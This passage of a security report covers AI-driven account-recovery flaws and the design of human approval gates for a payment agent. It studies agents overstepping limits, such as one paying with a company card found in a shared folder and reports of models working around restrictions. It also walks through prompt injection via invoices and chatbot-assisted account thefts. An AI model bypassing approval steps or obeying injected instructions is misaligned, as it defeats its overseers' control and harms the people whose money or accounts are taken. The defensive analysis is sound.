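That program looks up what the account requires, such as a printed recovery code and a second code sent through the clerk's manager. The clerk enters both on a web page that the model cannot read. If both are correct, the program issues a temporary pass. If either is wrong, or if the program cannot complete the check, it refuses. The model can explain the refusal but cannot reverse it.

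The reset tool should not let the model choose where the reset link goes. Hashemi Rad and colleagues published the code for their shop's tool, which takes an account and an email address. According to its description, the model should use only a verified address already on the account, but the code checks only that the account exists. An attacker who persuades the model to use a different address can therefore have the link sent there. If the tool accepted only an account and took the address from the shop's records, persuading the model would not change where the link goes.

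The employer must then protect those records. In the hackers' video, the chatbot linked a new address to the account before sending the code there. A program that only compared the destination with the current record would allow this, because the record would already contain the thief's address. Adding an address should require the same evidence as a reset, and the program should wait several days before sending recovery codes to a new address.

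The check also belongs in the code that sends the link, where a single check covers every route to that code. If each route has its own check, a programmer may leave one out, which appears to be what happened at Meta. Before each release, an automated test can request that a test account's link be sent to an unregistered address and confirm that the server rejects the request.

A second program can check for failures by comparing the address each link is sent to with the addresses on file the day before. Instagram should never have sent a link to an unregistered address, so this check could have triggered an alarm at the first theft.

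Experiments give this approach only partial support. Hashemi Rad and colleagues added code that checked each proposed action against the shop's policy and records. The average failure rate under the planned story fell by about 8 points, to 31%. It did not fall further partly because such code cannot detect violations that are evident only in the conversation. The rate also includes legitimate requests that the agent left unfinished, and blocking forbidden actions may not prevent those failures. Checking the destination of a reset link is easier because the account's records contain all the information needed.

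The researchers also tried a second model that read the whole conversation and could block an action. It reduced failures by about 9 points, but the action went ahead if the check failed to run, which would be dangerous for account resets. A second model can usefully raise an alarm, but it should not be able to approve a reset that the code would refuse.

Code also enforces bad rules. If the rule accepts a staff number as proof of identity, the program will give the clerk's account to anyone who knows that clerk's number. The employer still has to choose good evidence and limit what the model can read before the person has provided that evidence.

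Some genuine owners will be unable to supply the required proof. Instagram users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they could not reach a human about the problem. An employer's software should pass these cases to the exceptions team, along with a record of every failed check. The team should not treat the model's assessment that someone seemed genuine as evidence.

### Automated callers and cloned voices

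Attackers can also use software to make the requests. The simulated customer in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests was an automated impostor that told a story, answered questions and adapted to refusals without a person directing it, so the results may be a better guide to automated attacks than to human ones. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to play a dishonest customer, and the researchers discarded those runs. Such refusals would slow a criminal, who could still try again or use another model.

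Attackers may already have automated their side of the Instagram conversations. Android Authority reported, based on hackers' claims, that some were using scripts and Telegram bots to talk to Meta's assistant.

An automated caller can use a cloned voice on the telephone. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted genuine recordings as the same speaker only 10 percentage points more often than they accepted clones. By the formula above, a help desk that relied only on such a judgement and helped 97% of owners would also help at least 87% of impostors with clones of that quality. The listeners heard recordings, not live conversation, so it is still unknown how often a persistent automated caller with a cloned voice would succeed against a real help desk.

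Cheaper attempts make more targets worth attacking. An attack is profitable on average if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the value of the account. Suppose an account is worth $500 to a thief. If a human caller's time costs $20 per attempt, the success rate must be above 4%. If an automated attempt costs 10 cents, it only has to be above 0.02%. A thief targeting a help desk that lets through one impostor in 1,000 would therefore lose money on average with human callers but make money with software.

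Limiting attempts on each account is not enough against such a caller. If a service had 20,000 accounts and allowed two attempts on each, an attacker could make 40,000 attempts. If one in 1,000 succeeded, the attacker would take over about 40 accounts. The service also needs to limit failures across all accounts and require evidence that conversation cannot replace, such as a saved recovery code. A machine that perfectly imitated the clerk's voice would find that code as hard to guess as any other stranger would.

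### When automation is worth the risk

Software can apply the same check at any hour, and an upset caller cannot wear it down as they can human staff. It also records every step. Meta could identify the affected accounts and cancel unused links because it had such records, although they did not always show whether the owner or a thief had logged in. A correction to the code takes effect in every later conversation, whereas a help desk has to retrain its agents one by one.

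Automation may also help people get their accounts back. In December 2025, before the thefts, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. That increase is relative, so the rate could have risen from 50% to 65% or from 10% to 13%. State attorneys general have urged Meta to hire more staff to deal with stolen accounts, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

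The main argument against automation is that every attacker can use the same flaw at once. Suppose human agents receive 10,000 calls from impostors a year and wrongly grant 5% of them, or 500. Software replaces the agents and stops every impostor, but has a 1% chance each year of developing a flaw that lets attackers steal 20,000 accounts in six weeks. On average, the software loses 200 accounts a year, fewer than the human agents' 500. But losing 20,000 accounts that quickly may do an organisation much more harm than losing 500 spread over each year, and if the chance of a flaw is above 2.5%, the software loses more accounts even on average.

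Nobody knows how likely such a flaw is, but an organisation can control how long one lasts. Instagram's flaw affected an average of 460 people a day, so finding it after one day would have limited the damage to about that many people. If each flaw were found that quickly, the software would do slightly better than the human agents in this example, even if a new flaw appeared every year.

An automatic limit on resets can contain the damage further. The hypothetical help desk receives about 33 requests a day, so its software could stop and alert someone after 100 resets in a day. An attacker could trigger the limit deliberately and leave genuine employees locked out until a person investigated, which is a reason to keep some human agents available. As with telephone resets, the software should not be able to reset privileged accounts.

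## Closing the ways around an AI agent's approval step

An AI agent that can send payments or delete files may do serious damage within seconds, so a company may want a person to approve its riskiest actions. This approval step will probably need a fallback, because the approver may be asleep, on a plane or without a phone.

Suppose a company's AI agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and pays about 600 invoices a month. About 30 are for more than $10,000, and each of those payments needs the finance director's passkey. These figures are invented.

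### How the gate works

The company has to decide what triggers the approval step, who approves, what proof that person gives and what the approval covers. Here the payment amount triggers it, the finance director approves with a passkey, and each approval covers one payment to one bank account.

The director can't just log in at nine and let the agent work under that login all day. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), the usual assumption of "authenticate once, trust for the session" does not hold for agents, whose behaviour and security context change rapidly. For example, an agent that handled ordinary invoices all morning may open a malicious one in the afternoon.

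The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, explains a draft standard for approvals using the example of an agent that pays suppliers. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out the steps. Say the agent asks the payment system to send $48,000 to a printing firm. The payment system checks with a separate policy service, which refuses but marks the refusal as one that an approval could change. The payment system then files a request, and a director approves it. The payment system checks with the policy service again, with the approval attached, and sends the money only if the service now allows the payment.

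The second check matters because the company may have blocked the supplier in the meantime, or the director may have withdrawn the approval. The refusal stands until the policy service allows the request. McGuinness calls this "deny, but escalate" in *Authorization denied is no longer enough*.

An older OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets one system request approval from a person on a separate device, so the director need not be at the computer where the agent runs. NHIMG's *CIBA adds human approval to agent actions beyond the browser* describes this approval as a separate event that covers a specific action, period and user.

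### Three threats

An outsider may take over the approver's account. Because the passkey is hard to steal, the outsider is more likely to ask the help desk to replace it. In the attack that ReliaQuest investigated at a manufacturer, the help desk reset the finance chief's password and MFA for an impostor. If such an account could approve an agent's payments, the impostor could register a new passkey and approve them, and the records would show only valid approvals.

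An outsider may also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. SpruceID, an identity company, compares prompt injection with a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. A manipulated agent can't produce the director's passkey, but it can describe the payment to the director misleadingly or use a route that needs no passkey.

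The agent may also bypass the approval step without any attacker, while trying to finish its task. Suppose the director is on a flight and the printing firm threatens to stop work. The agent finds a company card number in a shared folder and pays with it. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents can try several paths to a goal in unpredictable ways, and may find "orphaned credentials", such as a working key that nobody looks after any more.

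There is some evidence that AI agents work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes did so, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Nick Davis of Okta, quoted by the OpenID Foundation, said that an agent that meets a policy boundary today "works around it in increasingly complex ways". Davis gave no figures, and Okta sells access-control products.

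Some developers want to train this behaviour out of the model. A September 2026 draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide models from 2027 onward, so nobody can yet tell how reliably they will follow it. Even if they usually do, the company should still remove the card number from the shared folder.

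The company has to deal with each threat separately, because a stronger passkey won't stop an agent that has a card number, and an impostor who controls the director's account remains a threat however well the agent behaves.

The comparison between approval gates and help desks still rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Companies and prosecutors have documented or alleged intrusions in which impostors got into accounts through account recovery. An approval gate with a weaker fallback has the same structure, so it should have the same weakness. But there appear to be no published figures on how often attackers or agents get past approval gates through a fallback, or on which fallback fails most often. The calculations below show how the routes combine, but they don't estimate how often real companies lose money this way.

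### Listing the fallbacks

The company can draw an access graph for the approval step, like the one for the payroll clerk's account, with "a payment above $10,000 goes out" as the thing to protect. In the original design, the graph has eight routes to that payment besides the director's own passkey.

| Fallback | Proof it demands | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for 24 hours | None, and the payment goes out | The request expires unpaid |
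| A deputy approves | A password and a texted code | The deputy's own passkey |
| The director replies to an email | Access to the director's mailbox | Remove it |
| Standing approval for known suppliers | None after the first approval | One bank account, a maximum amount and an end date |
| Emergency override | A written reason | The reason only speeds up the request, and an approver's passkey is still required |
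| Company card or bank website | Credentials the agent can reach | Remove them, or put the same gate in front of them |
| Several payments under $10,000 | None | One running total across all routes |
| Help desk replaces the director's passkey | A staff number and a manager's word | A visit in person, then a day's wait before the new passkey can approve payments |

The company card is the easiest route to overlook, because it isn't part of the payment system. The company can find such routes by listing everything that moves money, including refunds, expense claims and payroll, and checking which of these the agent can reach. It should also look for stored keys that still work after the project that needed them has ended.

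Two more ways around the approval step don't look like payments. Someone who can edit the supplier list can replace the printing firm's bank account with their own before the invoice arrives, and the director will then approve a payment that looks normal. An administrator who can raise the limit from $10,000 to $1 million can exempt nearly every invoice from approval. Okta's 2023 warning described intruders who similarly removed the second factor from a company's login rules. Changing the limit, the list of approvers or a supplier's bank details should therefore require at least as much proof as a payment.

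### Proof as strong as the gate's

A fallback should require evidence as strong as the approval step requires. At the hypothetical rates given earlier for the payroll clerk's account (0.01% for the passkey, 1% for an email fallback and 5% for a telephone reset), an outsider would get an approval 5.96% of the time.

Suppose the company removes the email fallback, gives a deputy a passkey and requires both people to appear in person for a replacement, a check that 0.1% of impostors pass. An outsider then has about a 0.11% chance (1 − 0.9999 × 0.999) of taking over each approver's account, and about a 0.22% chance of taking over at least one of the two. Adding the deputy doubles the risk, but it is still far below the 1% from the email fallback alone.

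The evidence can be of a different kind. If the director loses a phone on Friday evening, the deputy can approve with their own passkey. If both have lost their phones, either can show a passport at an office where colleagues know them.

The help desk may not treat a finance director's account as privileged, because the director can't change other people's access. But if the director can approve an AI agent's actions, an impersonator who gets the account reset could approve them too. The company should mark the account of anyone who can approve an agent's actions as privileged, and require two people to separately check any request to reset it.

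An organization could also have the payment system keep its own list of approvers' passkeys, so that resetting an approver's ordinary login would not affect payment approvals. But approvers will sometimes have to replace the passkeys on that list too, so the payment system needs its own recovery procedure, and whoever runs it becomes another target. Separate registration is worthwhile if a few trained people handle it in person, but not if the same help desk handles it by phone.

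After any passkey is replaced, the payment system should ignore the new one for a day and send a warning to the old contact details and the other approvers. The delay causes little disruption because the deputy can approve payments in the meantime. If the reset turns out to be wrongful, the company should revoke every approval the account gave afterward, while the bank can still stop some of the payments.

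### Keeping the agent out of the approval

The agent should be able to request an approval, but not choose who gives it, how they give it or which fallback applies. Otherwise, an agent under pressure to finish may learn that one deputy approves within a minute while the other asks questions, and send every request to the first. Ordinary code should pick the approver from a fixed list.

The agent should also be unable to complete the approval itself. Suppose the company sends a backup approval code to its accounts mailbox. The agent reads that mailbox to collect invoices, so it can also read the code. The code then proves only that someone or something could read the mailbox, though the designer may have intended it as proof that a person approved.

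The same problem arises when an agent runs under a person's own account. NIST notes that companies often do this for convenience, and that the agent can then impersonate the user. If the agent runs on the director's laptop with the director's open sessions, any approval page that accepts an existing login will accept the agent. NIST wants agents to have their own identities and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates them. The payment system can then refuse every approval from an agent's identity. Each use of the passkey should also require a fingerprint or PIN, which the agent doesn't have.

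The agent could still ask for the PIN. NIST describes elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. The protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools, and it includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. But a director used to answering the agent's questions may also answer a request for the PIN. Approvers should know that the agent never needs their PIN or a code, just as employees should know that callers from IT never need them.

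McGuinness's draft requires the approval service to check that the approver is eligible, including whether people may approve their own requests and whether a deputy has real authority. An ineligible person's approval doesn't count unless the company's policy explicitly allows the exception and records it. The draft lets an agent mark a request as an emergency, but the mark is only a signal and does not override the refusal. It also forbids the agent from making up information that a request form requires.

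The draft allows either a person or an automated system to evaluate requests, so a company might replace the director with a second AI model to save time. This would make the approval step more vulnerable to persuasion. Like a second help-desk agent, an AI reviewer helps only if it makes a separate check. If it uses the same model and reads the same invoice as the paying agent, text that fooled the agent will probably fool the reviewer too. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to stop a payment but not approve one above the limit.

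To test these controls, the company can give a copy of the agent a large invoice in a test system, tell it that the supplier must receive the money today, and make every approver unavailable. Testers can also leave a fake card number in a shared folder and see whether the agent uses it. As with trial calls to a help desk, even dozens of runs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of several percent. Testers would learn more by taking each credential the agent can reach and trying to send $48,000 with it directly. If the payment system refuses, the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

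### An approval for one payment

The director's approval should cover an exact payee and amount. Otherwise, an agent persuaded by a thief could get approval for a genuine $12,000 invoice and use it to send the thief $48,000.

The approval request should identify the payee by bank account number, not by name, because the thief can give an account any name. The payment system should also write the description that the director sees. If the agent writes it, the screen may show "printing, second quarter, as agreed" while the money goes somewhere else. A passkey proves that the director approved the request, but not that the director understood it. SpruceID recommends that such requests make sense without the conversation that led to them. For the $48,000 payment, the screen could show the account number, the amount, the matching order, and the date the supplier's bank details last changed.

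In McGuinness's draft, an approval normally applies to the same requester, action and resource, and to any other details the policy service lists as relevant. If developers record the amount as one of those other details but forget to list it, the approval doesn't depend on the amount. It is safer to make the amount part of the action, so that "pay $48,000" and "pay $12,000" are different actions.

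Software can check the match by comparing each field or by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the data. Changing even one digit of the amount produces a different hash. The draft recommends comparing fields when different companies' products have to work together, because two programs that format the same payment differently would calculate different hashes.

An approval for the right amount can still lead to a duplicate payment if the agent can use it twice. In the draft's example, an approval lasts four hours and by default can also cover an identical request made within that time. This is reasonable for opening a document, but a payment agent that gets no reply from the bank may try again and send another $48,000. The payment system should mark the approval as used before it sends the money. If the connection then fails, a person has to check whether the payment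 arrived.

If the printing firm bills in euros and the company keeps its records in dollars, a payment that requires approval of an exact dollar amount will fail, because the exchange rate will have changed slightly by the time the director approves it. The approval should cover the euro amount instead, which stays the same. If bank fees vary, the director can approve a maximum a few dollars higher. A 10% margin would be too generous, since it would let the agent overpay by $4,800.

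This rule limits what an attacker can do with an approval, but it doesn't help the director judge whether the invoice is genuine. If a thief has already changed the supplier's bank details, the director will approve a payment to the wrong account, so changes to those details need their own approval step. The payment system could also refuse to send a large payment to an account added in the past few days.

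### Limits that count every route

If the gate looks at each payment by itself, the agent can send $48,000 as five payments of $9,600. An outsider may tell it to, or it may work this out for itself while the director is away. The payment system should instead require approval whenever

S + a > $10,000,

where *a* is the new payment and *S* is the total that the agent has sent that supplier without approval in the past 30 days. The first $9,600 goes through. The second would bring the total to $19,200, so it needs the director.

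*S* has to include payments made by every route. If the payment system, the company card and the bank website each keep a separate total, the agent can send the supplier $10,000 through each, or $30,000 in all. The total also has to be up to date. If the agent sends two payments at the same moment by different routes, both may go through because neither yet appears in the total. The software can prevent this by adding each payment to the total before sending it and subtracting it if the payment fails.

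A limit for each supplier doesn't stop an attacker who invents suppliers, since ten fake ones could receive $100,000 between them. The company could also limit unapproved payments to suppliers added in the past 90 days to a combined total of $20,000 a month. An attacker could avoid this limit by waiting 90 days, so somebody should also check that new suppliers exist.

The running total will also catch honest suppliers. One that sends three $4,000 invoices in a month will need approval for the third. Each approval takes the director's time, and too many may weaken the approval step.

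### Standing approvals and tired approvers

If the company required approval for all 600 invoices, the director would get about 30 requests every working day instead of one or two. NIST compares this with MFA bombing, in which attackers send login prompts until the victim accepts one. People who get too many requests from agents learn to click "allow" without reading, to avoid interruptions. The approval then proves very little, although it still looks like a deliberate decision in the records.

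A standing approval reduces the number of requests. McGuinness notes in a draft that one broad approval can cut refusals and requests "by orders of magnitude" for agents that need many permissions. NIST mentions a similar idea called "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance.

A narrow standing approval is safer than a broad one. If the company's rent is $12,000 a month, the director could approve one monthly payment of up to that amount to the landlord's current bank account until the lease ends in December. An outsider who deceives the agent could then use this approval only to pay the landlord early. But if the director approves "all known suppliers up to $50,000" before going on holiday, the gate effectively has a new limit of $50,000. Any change to the landlord's bank details should cancel the standing approval, and the payment system should enforce this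 without waiting for the agent to report the change.

The director also needs to see the total of the standing approvals. Twenty approvals of $12,000 a month would let the agent send $240,000 a month without asking anyone. That may be fine if all the payments go to real landlords and insurers, but the director should know the total when deciding whether to allow it, and should review the list every few months.

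### Refusing when nobody can approve

A gate fails closed if it refuses the action whenever it can't complete the check. McGuinness's draft recommends failing closed when the payment system can't determine whether a request has an approval. The draft also requires the system to treat any unrecognised status as not approved.

The code should send a payment only when the request's status is "approved" and the policy service has allowed the payment. A programmer can easily write code that pays unless the status is "denied". Because a request can also expire, be cancelled or fail, that code would pay when the request has expired or the approval service has crashed. The company can test for this by switching off each service in turn, submitting a payment and checking that it isn't sent.

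The most dangerous default is to pay when nobody answers. The director may miss only a few requests in a normal month, but an outsider can look up when the director is speaking at a conference and send the invoice that morning. An outsider may also be able to prevent the director from answering, for example by flooding the approval service with requests.

A single check should cover every route, as with Instagram's reset links. For an AI agent, that check belongs in the service that releases the money, so that a new or forgotten tool can't bypass it.

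The main objection is that failing closed stops urgent work. If the director is unreachable 10% of the time, three of the company's 30 large payments will get stuck each month. Managers will soon demand an override, and one written in a hurry may not require much proof. The company can avoid this by naming deputies in advance. The table assumes that each deputy is also unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that the chance of an outsider taking over any one approver's account is 0.11%, as above.

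| Approvers | Stuck payments each month | Chance that an outsider gets an approver's account |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 3 | 0.11% |
| Director and one deputy | 0.3 | 0.22% |
| Director and two deputies | 0.03 | 0.33% |

With two deputies, a payment gets stuck about once every three years. The risk of a takeover triples, but it is still only a third of what an email fallback alone would add. In practice, payments will get stuck more often than this because people tend to be away together, at Christmas or at the same company event. The company should choose deputies in different places and make sure at least one is on duty whenever large payments are due. Each deputy should also approve a real payment now and then, since otherwise they may find out in an emergency that their passkey doesn't work.

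For the rare payment that still gets stuck, the agent can take a holding action, meaning a step that limits the harm of waiting and is easy to reverse. It could set money aside in the company's own account, prepare the payment so that approval takes a minute, or tell the printing firm that the invoice is waiting for approval. It could also schedule the payment for the next morning, but only if the payment lapses without approval. Scheduling a payment that goes out unless somebody cancels it restores the default the company was trying to remove. Sending half the money is not a holding action, because the company may never get it back.

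Some payments would still be late, but for most invoices a late fee is small next to $48,000 sent to a thief. If a day's delay in a payment would ruin the company, the director should approve it before leaving. If the company allows emergency access, McGuinness's draft recommends requiring a business reason, keeping the access as short as practical, telling the people responsible and reviewing its use afterward. These measures limit the damage from a bad approval, but they don't replace the passkey.

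For some agents, doing nothing is dangerous. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes analysing security information and acting on it among the possible uses of agents. If such an agent sees an intruder copying files at three in the morning and has to wait for approval, the intruder can keep copying. The company could let the agent disconnect a laptop from the network without approval, because a person can reconnect it in a few minutes, but require approval before the agent erases the laptop. Even disconnecting can do harm if the machine runs a factory or a hospital ward. For those machines, engineers should decide beforehand what the safe action is, because refusing to act may not be safe.

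### What the standards cover so far

Standards bodies have started to address these problems, but much of the work is unfinished. *Back to the Future* lists several existing and emerging standards. Rich Authorization Requests let software request a narrow permission, such as one payment, instead of general access to an account. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the limits over when one agent passes a task to another, so that the second agent doesn't have more authority than the first. The IETF draft *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (September 2026) describes how a policy decision can shape the token a system issues. For the invoice agent, that could mean a token that works for one supplier and one amount.

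NIST is still deciding what its project on agents should produce. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's identity with a human's for actions that need approval, and leave the question open. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) The project's first stage will cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help much if the printing firm's agent starts negotiating with the company's.

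McGuinness's profile is the most directly useful of these documents for designing an approval step, but it is a draft that the OpenID working group adopted in May 2026 and is still refining. It covers how systems request an approval, track it and check it again before acting. It leaves the approval policy and the approver's screen to each organisation, so the company itself sets the rule requiring the finance director's passkey and decides what proof a deputy must give. A company buying agent software should ask the supplier what happens when an approver doesn't answer, who can replace the approver's passkey, and whether the software can make payments that bypass the approval step.
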